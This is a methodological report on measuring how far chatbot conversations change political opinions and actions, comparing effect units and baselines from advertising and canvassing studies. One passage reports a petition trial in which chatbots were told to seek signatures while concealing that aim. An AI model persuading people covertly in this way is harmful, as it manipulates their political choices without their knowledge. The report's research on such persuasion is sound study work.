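# Effect sizes and baselines for measuring persuasion by conversational AI

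## How a persuasion effect is measured and in what units

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn how to reply from very large amounts of text. Persuasion by a chatbot is the change that a conversation with it causes in what people think or do. Since 2024, political scientists, psychologists and AI laboratories have measured that change in randomised experiments. Most of these experiments are about politics, and most use paid participants who talk to the chatbot for a few minutes. Each experiment yields an effect size, which is a number for how much what people think or do after the conversation differs from what they would have thought or done without it.

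Studies report the effect sizes of chatbots in several units, and the same result can look small in one unit and large in another. Interpreting a result also requires a baseline, which is the effect size that earlier research leads one to expect in a new trial. Baselines come from experiments on advertisements, doorstep conversations and mailings, which researchers had conducted for decades before chatbots arrived. A result near its baseline suggests that the chatbot was about as persuasive as other forms of persuasion.

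### One trial, step by step

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,950 adults in the United Kingdom that follows the usual order. Participants first rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. The petitions were real, on subjects such as proportional representation and the treatment of mother pigs. Software then randomly assigned about a fifth of participants to a control group and the rest to a chatbot that used one of eight persuasion strategies. Everyone chatted through the same interface for two to ten turns. The persuasive chatbots had instructions to get a signature without revealing that aim, while the control group's chatbot discussed fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Afterwards, participants repeated the ratings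 and could sign the petition with their name and email address.

Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standardised units more among treated participants than in the control group, and the share who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher. Both figures are average treatment effects, the mean outcome in the treated group minus the mean outcome in the control group. The reasoning behind the subtraction is easiest to see for one person. Write Y(1) for the answer she would give after a persuasive conversation and Y(0) for the answer she would give without one. Her own effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but she can only live through one of the two, so nobody ever observes it. Over a whole group the average effect is

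average treatment effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0),

and the control group's mean stands in for the missing second term. Random assignment is what licenses the substitution. Because chance alone decides who talks about pigs and who talks about fluoride, the two groups have on average the same mix of ages, parties and opinions, and of traits that nobody thought to ask about. If participants could choose their own conversation, people already drawn to a cause would pick the chatbot that argued for it.

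Dropout can upset this balance when more people leave one group than the other. In the petition trial, 2.9% of participants left after assignment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) lost a similar share in most of the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with some sign that the losses differed between groups. They repeated the analysis with each missing final answer set to the person's first answer, which assumes the conversation had no effect on those who left, and their main results held.

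An average treatment effect is an estimate, and another draw of the same lottery would have produced a slightly different one. The standard error states how much the estimate would vary from draw to draw. For a plain difference in means it is

standard error = √(sT²/nT + sC²/nC),

where sT and sC are the standard deviations of the answers in the treated and control groups (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from its group's mean) and nT and nC are the numbers of people. With a standard deviation of 27 on a 0–100 scale and 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 1.2 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% confidence interval. Across many repetitions of the trial, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. In a trial at Yale University, for example, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks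 Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found an effect of 0.363 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard error of 0.027. The interval runs from 0.31 to 0.42.

Asking the question before the conversation as well, which gives a pre-treatment measure, makes the interval narrower. People differ from one another far more than a ten-minute chat can move them, and the first answer accounts for most of that variation. Researchers therefore fit a regression, a statistical model that in effect compares treated and control participants who started with similar opinions. If first and final answers correlate at 0.8, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the 1.2 points above become 0.7. Some teams analyse the final answer and others analyse the change from first to final, but the estimated effect is the same if the regression includes the first answer.

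Reporting how much people changed their answers, without a control group, can overstate a persuasion effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small experiment with 83 participants, found that 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them changed their opinion, but so did 31% of those with a balanced chatbot and 33% of those whose chatbot reinforced their view. The difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots is 28 percentage points, less than half of the raw 59%. With only 27 people in one group and 29 in the other, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 53 points.

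People change their answers for many reasons besides persuasion. Someone whose settled view is near 45 may click 30 one time and 50 the next. If a study selects participants with low first answers, many of them will have answered below their usual view, and their second answers will rise on average even if nobody argues with them. This is called regression to the mean, and it matters most in studies that follow only people who began as opponents. News between two surveys can also move answers. These influences affect the control group too, so subtracting its result from the treated group's removes them.

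The control group's activity determines which influences are removed when its results are subtracted from the treatment group's. In the experiment behind *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with a chatbot about travel. Six of the study's twelve topics concerned relations between people and AI chatbots, so merely using one might have taught participants something relevant. Because the control group also used one, the estimate excludes that influence. The Yale control group watched an unrelated video, so the 0.363 includes any effect of talking to a chatbot apart from its arguments. That effect is probably small for a question about college tuition.

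### Control group, comparator and baseline

Persuasion researchers use the word "baseline" for several different things. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues use it for the opinion questions asked before the conversation, a language model without extra training in persuasion, and a simple regression that they compare with a more complex one. Chen and colleagues call participants who disagreed beforehand "baseline opponents". Informally, the word often means the control group or the human persuader with whom the chatbot is compared.

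In this report, "baseline" means the effect size that earlier experiments lead one to expect. The word could also refer to three things measured within the trial, but those already have names. The pre-treatment measure is a participant's opinion before the conversation. The control group consists of participants randomly assigned to receive no persuasion, and subtracting their mean from the treated group's mean gives the effect of being persuaded. A comparator is a rival form of persuasion, such as an advertisement or a human advocate, and subtracting its mean instead shows which persuader did better.

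One trial can contain both a control group and a comparator. For its questions on immigration, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had some participants watch a video unrelated to politics, some watch a human advocate argue a position for 30 to 60 seconds, and others talk with a chatbot arguing the same position. If opinion ended at 50 after the unrelated video, 58 after the advocate and 59 after the chatbot, the chatbot's effect would be 9 points and its advantage over the advocate 1 point. The 1-point advantage alone would not show whether either of them persuaded anyone.

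Summaries of the literature often report the advantage of language models over human persuaders, which is easily confused with their persuasive effect relative to a control group. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between language models and human persuaders of 0.02 standardised units, which they could not distinguish from zero. The difference could be this small if both were ineffective or if both were highly effective, and only trials with a control group can show which is the case.

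Once the effect has been measured, a baseline helps readers judge whether 9 points is a lot. If earlier trials of similar messages on similar people found 8 points, the chatbot is unremarkable, but if they found 2, it is highly persuasive. The comparison is valid only if both numbers are in the same unit and measure the same kind of outcome.

### Scale points and shifts in support

Scale points measure movement along an opinion scale. Trials use scales of different lengths, so the first task is to put them on a common one from 0 to 100:

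effect on 0–100 = effect on the original scale × 100 / (highest value − lowest value).

A scale from 1 to 5 spans four units, so each unit equals 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of 0.05 is therefore 1.25 points, and the Yale trial's 0.363 is about 9 points. Dividing by five instead of four, an easy mistake with a "five-point scale", would turn the Yale figure into about 7 points. On a scale from 1 to 7, each unit equals 16.7 points.

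The conversion treats every step as equal, so moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" counts as much as moving from "neither" to "agree". On a single five-point question, a participant can only move in multiples of 25 points, so no one person can shift by 9 points. A mean shift of 9 could come from 36 people in a hundred going up one step and the rest not moving, or from 50 going up one step and 14 going down one.

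A second unit is the shift in support, measured in percentage points. The researcher chooses a cutoff on the scale, counts every participant above it as a supporter, and subtracts the share of supporters in the control group from the share in the treated group. Chen and colleagues, for example, counted any agreement with the advocated position as support and grouped indifference with opposition, so a participant who moved from "strongly disagree" to "neither" added nothing to the shift in support, while one who moved from "neither" to "agree" counted in full.

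The two units are only loosely related, because the same rise in the mean can accompany different changes in support. Suppose 100 people are surveyed and a score above 50 counts as support. If ten of them move from 45 to 55 and the rest do not move, the mean rises by one point and support rises by ten percentage points. If those ten instead move from 5 to 15, the mean rises by the same one point but support does not change. If all 100 people move up by one point, the mean again rises by one point, but the only new supporters are people who were within a point of the threshold, and there may be none.

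Real trials show the same slack. In their second experiment Chen and colleagues tested chatbots on three issues and reported both units for each. In every case the figure is the effect against a control group that watched an unrelated video:

| Position the chatbot argued for | Effect on the 1–5 scale | Converted to 0–100 | Shift in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 federal minimum wage | 0.434 | 10.9 points | 12.5 percentage points |
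| Restroom access for transgender people by the gender they live | 0.212 | 5.3 points | 6.0 percentage points |
| In-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants | 0.476 | 11.9 points | 20.3 percentage points |

The minimum-wage and tuition chatbots moved average opinion by statistically indistinguishable amounts. But the tuition chatbot gained far more new supporters, a difference well outside sampling error. The most likely reason is that more people started just short of agreement on tuition, which depends more on the audience and the survey wording than on the chatbot.

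The choice of unit can change whether one treatment appears more persuasive than another. Pooled over the three issues, campaign advertisements beat the chatbots by 0.059 on the 1–5 scale, a gap unlikely to arise by chance alone, yet the shares of supporters were practically identical. The paper's text gives the difference in shares as 0.001 percentage points, but the regression table shows that 0.001 is a proportion, so the difference is 0.1 percentage points, which is still negligible.

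Persuasion effects are often misread because the terms used to report them are confusing. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions on a 0–100 scale in their 2025 experiments and labelled the effects "pp", the usual abbreviation for percentage points. An effect of 10 pp here means that the average answer was 10 points higher, not that 10% of voters changed sides. No one would have changed sides if everyone moved from 60 to 70, but everyone would have if they all moved from 45 to 55. The same paper also describes one instruction to the chatbot as 27% more persuasive than another. That percentage is based on the ratio of their effects, 10.60 and 8.34, which differ by little more than 2 scale points.

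Later work also mixes these units. Hackenburg and colleagues introduce their petition trial by citing earlier effects on attitudes of "10 percentage points (pp) or more" and asking whether effects on behaviour are comparable. Some of those earlier effects are changes in an average score on a scale, while the 19.7-point effect on signing is a difference in the share of people who signed. We therefore can't tell from the larger figure for signing whether the chatbots moved behaviour more than opinion.

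### Standardised effects

To compare trials whose scales have nothing in common, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. The best-known version is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / s,

where s is usually the standard deviation pooled over the two groups. In small samples d runs slightly too high, and Hedges' g corrects it by multiplying by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), with N the total number of participants. For 40 people the correction takes off 2%; for 2,000 it is invisible.

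A meta-analysis has to standardise effects when its studies measure opinions on different scales. The seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues used five-point scales, 101-point scales and a yes-or-no choice. None of them reported a standardised effect, so Hölbling and colleagues calculated the effects from means, standard deviations and test statistics. They excluded four other studies because the published figures were insufficient for the calculation and the studies' authors did not supply enough data to complete it.

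Dividing an effect in points by the standard deviation converts it to standardised units, and multiplying converts it back. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that disclose their persuasive intent, reports a mean of 47.15 and a standard deviation of 27.41 for opinions on a 0–100 scale before the conversation. With that standard deviation, the Yale trial's 9-point effect would be 0.33 standard deviations, and the petition trial's effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be about 4 points. These conversions are rough because each trial has its own standard deviation.

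The weakness of d is that it depends on how much participants' answers vary. If answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is 29, and a shift of 4 points gives d = 0.14. If the trial includes only people who start below 50, again spread evenly, the standard deviation halves and the same shift gives d = 0.28. The value doubles because the participants' answers are more alike, even though the participants are no easier to persuade.

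The size of a standardised effect also depends on which standard deviation is used. Hackenburg and colleagues divided the change in support for the petition by the standard deviation of the first answers, which keeps the result close to an ordinary d. An analyst could instead divide by the standard deviation of the changes, which vary less than half as much as opinions do when first and final answers correlate at 0.9. The same movement then comes out 2.2 times as large. A standardised effect is therefore almost impossible to interpret unless its denominator is reported. The customary labels, under which 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium, don't help much because they take no account of what persuasion usually achieves, which a baseline would show.

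### The persuasion rate

A shift in support of 5 points is a different achievement in a population where 90% already agree and in one where 10% do. It also means something different when only a few people saw the message. The persuasion rate adjusts for both. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to set results on consumers, voters, donors and investors side by side. As a proportion it is

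f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0).

In this formula, yT and yC are the shares of the treated and control groups who end up taking the action or holding the view, and eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message. The term y0 is the share who would have taken the action or held the view without any message. The first fraction scales the difference between the groups up to full exposure, and the second expresses it as a share of the people who would not have acted or held the view without the message.

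To derive the formula, suppose that a share y0 of people are already convinced, and that the message reaches a share e of the remaining 1 − y0 and converts a fraction f of those it reaches. The final share convinced is then y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treated group's and solving for f gives the persuasion rate. This assumes that exposure is random and that f is the same in both groups. Researchers usually can't observe y0, so they substitute yC, the final share convinced in the control group, which is exact when no one in that group received the message.

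Take a chatbot trial in which 40% of the control group and 53% of the treated group support a policy, every treated participant had the conversation and no control participant did. Then

f = (0.53 − 0.40)/(1 − 0) × 1/(1 − 0.40) = 0.13/0.60 ≈ 0.22,

so the conversation won over about 22% of the people who did not already agree. A shift of 13 points is realistic. Chen and colleagues give about that much in their text for a question on college tuition, although their appendix has 15.5, which from the same starting level would make the rate 26%.

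Two examples from DellaVigna and Gentzkow show what the adjustments do. In a 1926 study, a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%. Dividing the 9-point increase by the 67% who would not otherwise have registered gives a persuasion rate of 13.4%. In a hypothetical example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of the treated group receives it and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The mailing adds one vote per hundred people in the treated group, but it persuades half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

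The denominator of the persuasion rate shrinks as initial support grows, so the same shift produces a higher rate when few people are left to convince. A 13-point rise is a persuasion rate of 14% if support starts at 10%, and 65% if it starts at 80%. Converting a shift into a rate therefore requires the control group's level of support. The petition trial's 19.7-point shift would be a rate of 22% if 10% of the control group signed, and 39% if 50% did.

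Among people who would not support the policy without the message, the persuasion rate should be the share who support it after the message. In notation, this is the probability that Y(1) = 1 given that Y(0) = 0, where 1 stands for support and 0 for its absence. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) notes that this quantity depends on two outcomes that no one can observe in the same person. Researchers usually assume monotonicity, which means that the message may win people over but drives nobody away. In the example with 40% and 53%, the net gain of 13 people in a hundred then consists of 13 conversions. Without the assumption, it could equally consist of 25 conversions and 12 defections, and the true rate would be 25/60, or 42%. The two percentages alone are consistent with any rate from 22% to 88%.

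The formula has another flaw when exposure is partial. Its first fraction describes the people whom the assignment reached, while its second describes everyone in the sample. If people who open the door to a canvasser differ from those who don't, the product describes neither the people reached nor the whole sample. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), Jun and Lee conclude that the commonly used formula generally fails to estimate the causal persuasion rate and often overstates it. They also compare published rates for voter turnout with the lowest values that the data strictly support. Chatbot trials in which all treated participants hold the conversation avoid this flaw. They still need monotonicity, the assumption that the message dissuades no one, and arguments about immigration or transgender rights could well put some listeners off.

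A persuasion rate also leaves out how many people a message reaches. If a campaign got 1% of an electorate to talk to the chatbot in the worked example, and those people were like the participants, support would rise by 0.01 × 0.22 × 0.60, or 0.13 percentage points.

### One election trial in several units

Before the 2024 American presidential election, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had more than 2,300 people talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. Reports of the experiment give its results in different units. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the movement was a couple of percentage points. The Spokesman-Review reported that 1 voter in 25 went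 from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. Futurism reported that the chatbot for Harris won over 1 participant in 21 and the chatbot for Trump 1 in 35.

These figures can all be true at once. The first two are scale points, even though the researcher's phrase suggests a share of voters. The fractions count people who changed their voting intention, but the phrase "one out of every 21 participants" omits the correct denominator. *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* gives it for the chatbot that argued for Trump, which changed the intention of one in 35 of the people who had first said they would not vote for him. A fraction of the people not yet convinced becomes a persuasion rate after subtracting those who would have switched anyway. If half of the participants started out unwilling to vote for Harris, one in 21 of that half is 2.4% of all participants.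 The 3.9 points could come from likely Trump voters who rated their preference for Harris at 5 before the conversation and at 9 afterwards, and who still intended to vote for Trump.

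## What persuasion experiments found before chatbots

A chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, but whether that effect is unusually large depends on the baseline. Earlier experiments with other kinds of message found average effects ranging from about zero to several points. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured, when they measured it and whether people could ignore the message.

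### Campaign contact in general elections

The lowest baseline comes from campaigning in the weeks before an election. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments and comparable natural experiments in the United States, then added nine studies of their own. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertising. The studies measured votes for the candidate whose side made contact, or ratings of that candidate where researchers had not asked about votes. In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election raised the candidate's share by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one vote for every 800 people contacted, or about one for every 175 at the top of the interval.

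This is the "minimal effects" finding, a name that goes back to studies of American campaigns in the 1940s and 1950s. Critics of those studies objected that opposing campaigns might each persuade many people but cancel each other out. Randomly assigning individual voters deals with this objection, because an opposing campaign doesn't know who was treated and can't aim its reply at them alone.

Few earlier experiments had measured the effect of personal conversation precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with a national canvassing organisation, Working America, during elections in 2015 and 2016. The organisation first enrolled voters by mail in online surveys on many subjects. Canvassers then visited these voters and, if the enrolled person came to the door, either argued for a candidate or held a placebo conversation. The analysis compared only people who answered the door, so voters who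 were not home did not dilute the estimate. In the experiments with outcomes from the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020. In an evenly split electorate, the standard deviation of a vote is 50 percentage points, so the effect is −0.25 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain the weaker result in the general election, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. They argue that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard most of what they care to remember about the candidates, and most choose by party. Primary voters can't do this because the candidates all belong to the same party. The argument applies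 only to advertising and direct contact, and doesn't cover how far a candidate's positions or news coverage move votes.

Working America's canvassing may be an exception. The group used its early experiments to find voters who responded to canvassing, and concentrated on them late in the campaign. Among those voters in Ohio, canvassing appeared to raise support for its presidential candidate by 2.75 points (0.30 to 5.20), though this estimate compares changes over time among contacted and uncontacted voters, without random assignment. Kalla and Broockman's policy brief *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) puts the gain from such targeting in one state at 5.6 votes per 100 conversations. The two figures probably describe the same result, since one person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes.

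### Advertisements shown in surveys

Participants in survey experiments cannot freely ignore a message, and they usually report their opinions within minutes. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports such experiments from 29 weeks between March and November 2016, on samples of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans from the polling company YouGov. Participants watched one or two presidential campaign advertisements, or an advertisement for car insurance. Across 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, a campaign advertisement moved the rating of its target candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Vote intention shifted by 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of the same size, so that effect is indistinguishable from zero.

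Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect came from a mix of a few very persuasive advertisements and many useless ones. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and viewers in battleground states responded much like viewers elsewhere.

Campaigns run similar tests before they buy airtime. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid the technology company Swayable to test their videos on online participants, while a control group watched a public service announcement. The company's archive holds 146 such experiments on 617 advertisements for or against candidates. Participants rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The average advertisement moved this rating, converted to a 0–100 scale, by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidential level and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential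 race.

The 2018 figure is the least reliable because participants that year could answer "no opinion", and the analysis dropped those who did, who were more common in the control group. Advertisements also differed in quality. The standard deviation of their true effects was about half the average effect. An advertisement 50% better than average is worth finding for a campaign that reaches millions, but in the presidential race it would have added less than half a point to the effect.

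### Advertisements on social media

Those experiments test one or two messages at a time. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of the political advertisements in people's feeds. For six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removal had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or Trump's favourability, and the confidence intervals for favourability exclude effects above 0.024 standard deviations.

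The experiment is less conclusive about votes. People saw mostly advertisements for their own party, so Allcott and colleagues could estimate how much these added to that party's vote. They estimated 0.020 net votes per Facebook user, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. Net votes count a vote for the party's candidate as 1 and a vote for the opponent as −1, so the effect on vote share is half as large, 1.0 percentage point with an interval from −0.1 to 2.1. An effect of one point would matter in a close election, and this experiment can't rule it out. The paper's text also gives 0.0069 percentage points as the largest turnout effect consistent with the data, but no sample of this size could be that precise. The number is evidently a proportion, equal to 0.69 percentage points.

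The experiment also provides little evidence about winning over opponents, because 46% of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw were fundraising appeals and 26% were meant to persuade.

Smaller experiments with online advertising are less conclusive. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements by precinct, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and found a very small effect on the Democratic vote share. Allcott and colleagues converted that result and four others to net votes per thousand impressions. The estimates range from −0.4 to 23, and none is distinguishable from zero. The largest estimate, from advertisements about incumbents' performance in Mexican municipal elections, has a standard error of 14.

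*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a 2026 paper on turnout rather than persuasion, objects that averages hide effects on targeted groups. On Facebook and Instagram, Allcott and colleagues found no significant differences in effects between undecided voters and others, or between supporters of the two parties.

### Long conversations on the doorstep

Conversations about prejudice have produced larger and more lasting effects than late campaign contact. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested door-to-door canvassing in South Florida. Canvassers spent about ten minutes talking with voters about transgender people and about times when others had judged the voters for being different. A control group talked about an unrelated subject. The reduction in prejudice lasted at least three months. Broockman told WGBH, in *Study Finds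 Deep Conversations Can Reduce Transgender Prejudice* (2016), that it amounted to about 15 years of progress, comparing it with the 8.5-point improvement in opinion of gay people between 1998 and 2012.

In three later experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes the method. The canvasser asks for the voter's view on a policy, listens without judging, tells a story about someone the policy affects and asks for a story in return. The canvasser addresses misconceptions and makes arguments only after this exchange. In the immigration experiment, canvassers asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. Some voters in that experiment had a shorter conversation with the arguments but without the stories.

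Each effect below is an average across all the attitude questions and follow-up surveys, in standard deviations. The averages include some people who answered the door or the phone but refused to talk, so the effect is larger among those who began the conversation.

| Conversation | Everyone who answered | Those who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, doorstep, 2016 study | 0.16 | 0.22 |
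| Unauthorised immigrants, doorstep, stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Unauthorised immigrants, doorstep, arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, doorstep, personal stories and a video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, doorstep, stories from a video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, phone, personal stories | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Assuming a standard deviation of 27 points, which is typical for an opinion question on a 0–100 scale, the effects of conversations with stories are 2 to 6 points among people who began them. The true range is probably lower, because an average of many questions varies less from person to person than a single answer. The full conversation about immigration also had modest effects on policy support. Among everyone who came to the door, it raised the average share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. The share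 they supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, just short of statistical significance.

The 2016 effect was about twice as large as the one later found for a similar doorstep conversation on the same topic. First studies often overestimate effects, and this one included only 501 people, so the later figures are a safer baseline.

Conversations with arguments alone had no detectable effect. They also lasted only 5 minutes, compared with 11 for conversations with stories, so it is not certain whether the stories or the extra time made the difference. Kalla and Broockman think it was the stories, and point out that longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment.

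### Why the numbers differ

Campaigns shift votes on ballot measures more than votes for candidates in general elections. When Kalla and Broockman pooled experiments on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy and no party label appears on the ballot, mail and canvassing shifted the vote by 3.23 percentage points (1.44 to 5.03), compared with 0.13 points in general elections. Both sets of campaigns took place in ordinary life. For primaries the average was 4.51 points, which they describe as a clear and significant effect, but the interval runs from −1.40 to 10.42. One of the estimates in that average, for a candidate who knocked on doors in person, is 42 points with an interval from 5 to 80. Primaries therefore provide hardly any usable baseline.

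Policy opinions can move much further in a survey. In the first Yale experiment, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The video moved an index of immigration opinions by 0.349 on the 1–5 scale, or about 9 points out of 100. They chose the video because it had done well in earlier research, so an average message would probably achieve less. Still, as far as the data can show, no presidential advertisement in the 2016 experiments had a true effect close to that size.

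The effect of an early message can fade before election day, and a late message may have no effect even at first. In general elections, contact more than two months ahead moved votes by 2.13 points (−0.20 to 4.45) when researchers surveyed voters soon afterwards, and by −0.59 points when they surveyed them later. In Ohio in late August 2016, Working America's canvassing raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or 6 percentage points, but by election day the effect among the same voters was zero. When canvassers used the programme again in the last weeks, it had no detectable immediate effect. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, gained him about 5 points many months before an election, and the gain disappeared within a week.

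The effects of doorstep conversations about immigrants and transgender people did not fade in this way. The full immigration conversation changed policy views by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months, even though the 2018 midterm campaign kept immigration constantly in the news. Persuasive effects therefore don't always fade quickly, and a baseline has to specify when people heard the message and when they answered the question.

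Field experiments also differ from surveys in how many people the message reaches. The persuasion rate adjusts for this difference, but a plain average treatment effect does not. In the immigration experiment, 217,600 registered voters received an invitation to the first survey and 7,870 completed it. Canvassers later found 2,374 of those at home. The full conversation had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations among people who began it and 0.08 among people who came to the door. Averaged over everyone on the canvassers' list, of whom 30% came to the door, the effect would be 0.30 × 0.08, or 0.024, assuming the canvass had no effect on the rest. A chatbot trial in which every participant has the conversation estimates the first kind of effect. Comparing that estimate with the third kind would make an equally persuasive chatbot look five times as persuasive as the canvassers.

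However, failure to reach voters does not explain the minimal effects in general elections. Kalla and Broockman used the effect among people who were reached wherever the original study allowed it, and their own canvassers spoke with voters face to face.

Coppock and colleagues consider what readers would have seen if journals had published only the statistically significant results among their weekly estimates of favourability. Readers would have known of three advertisements that backfired and one that succeeded. The successful one had an effect of 0.432 on the five-point scale, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. That is 11 points out of 100, about nine times the average over all the experiments, and would make the effect in a chatbot trial look small by comparison.

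This problem affects the baselines unequally. Swayable's archive contains every qualifying test, whatever the result. Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five more field experiments with null results that nobody had written up, and the published field estimates include slightly fewer near zero than chance would produce. Adding the missing studies would move the field average, which is already close to zero, slightly closer to it.

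### Advertising or the doorstep as the reference

Survey experiments with advertisements match the usual chatbot trial almost exactly, because the participants are similar, have to attend to the message, and answer within minutes. There are many such experiments, and Swayable's set is complete. They also provide separate figures for presidential and lesser-known candidates, which studies of doorstep conversations about prejudice cannot provide.

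Chatbot conversations are also shorter than conversations on a doorstep. In the first Yale experiment, the median participant typed about 98 words and the chatbot about 258, while an 11-minute doorstep conversation runs to well over a thousand words. Canvassers who exchanged arguments with voters, but no stories, had no measurable effect, which suggests that two-way argument is not persuasive in itself.

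The argument for using doorstep canvassing as the baseline is that a chatbot, like a canvasser, asks for the person's view, answers objections and adapts to each reply, while an advertisement is the same for everyone. Chen and colleagues based their chatbots' instructions on training materials from earlier canvassing experiments, including advice to listen actively and build rapport. Someone who has to type replies is probably paying more attention than someone who watches a 30-second video. The doorstep experiments are also a harder test, because they measured opinions days or months later, in a survey with no visible link to the visit. The effects immediately after the conversation may well have been larger.

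This comparison may hold even though a chatbot has no life story to exchange, because it could relay someone else's. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, separated the kinds of storytelling in these conversations and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. In the second of the 2019 experiments, stories from people in a video worked as well as stories that canvassers and voters told each other, so the story apparently need not be the persuader's own.

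The advertising surveys are the better reference for answers given right after a conversation, because the expected effect depends more on the outcome and its timing than on the format. The doorstep experiments are more useful for judging what remains after weeks or months, especially for attitudes towards groups of people. Many chatbot trials measure answers given immediately after an interactive conversation about an ordinary policy question, which neither literature covers. These trials need a human message on the same issue for comparison, because almost any policy message would look powerful against the baseline from candidate advertisements.

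The choice of baseline can determine whether an effect seems large. In *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee compared the 2024 election trial's effects of 2 to 3 points with the minimal-effects literature and called the persuasion larger than expected. The near-zero average in that literature describes effects on votes close to election day in ordinary life. Presidential advertisements tested in surveys are a closer match. Their effect is about 1 point, which the chatbots also exceeded, but by a much smaller ratio.

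The table gives ranges for planning a chatbot trial and interpreting its results. Figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and effects on votes are in percentage points. A percentage point equals one point on a 0–100 scale only if each person's answer is scored as either 0 or 100.

| Setting and outcome | Expected effect | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for a candidate; campaign contact in the last two months of a general election | 0.1 percentage points (−0.3 to 0.6) | Expecting almost no change in votes from a chatbot campaign at that stage | Calling an immediate survey effect of 1 or 2 points large |
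| Vote for a candidate; contact more than two months ahead, question soon after | 2.1 percentage points (−0.2 to 4.5) | Expecting a few points at most from an early field trial | Carrying the effect forward to election day |
| Presidential candidate; advertisements in a survey, immediate answer | 0.7 to 1.2 points | Judging a chatbot's immediate effect on opinion of a famous candidate | Predicting votes, or effects on policy opinions |
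| Mostly lesser-known candidates; one advertisement in a survey, immediate answer | 1.2 to 2.3 points | Expecting somewhat more movement when voters know less | Using the upper figure for a presidential race |
| Vote share; six weeks of Facebook advertising, mostly to a party's own supporters | 1.0 percentage point (−0.1 to 2.1) | Expecting small totals from ordinary online advertising | Estimating the effect of one conversation, or of any message on opponents |
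| Ballot measures; mail, phone calls and canvassing | 3.2 percentage points (1.4 to 5.0) | Expecting more movement on policies than on candidates in the field | Treating 5 points as a ceiling for a survey |
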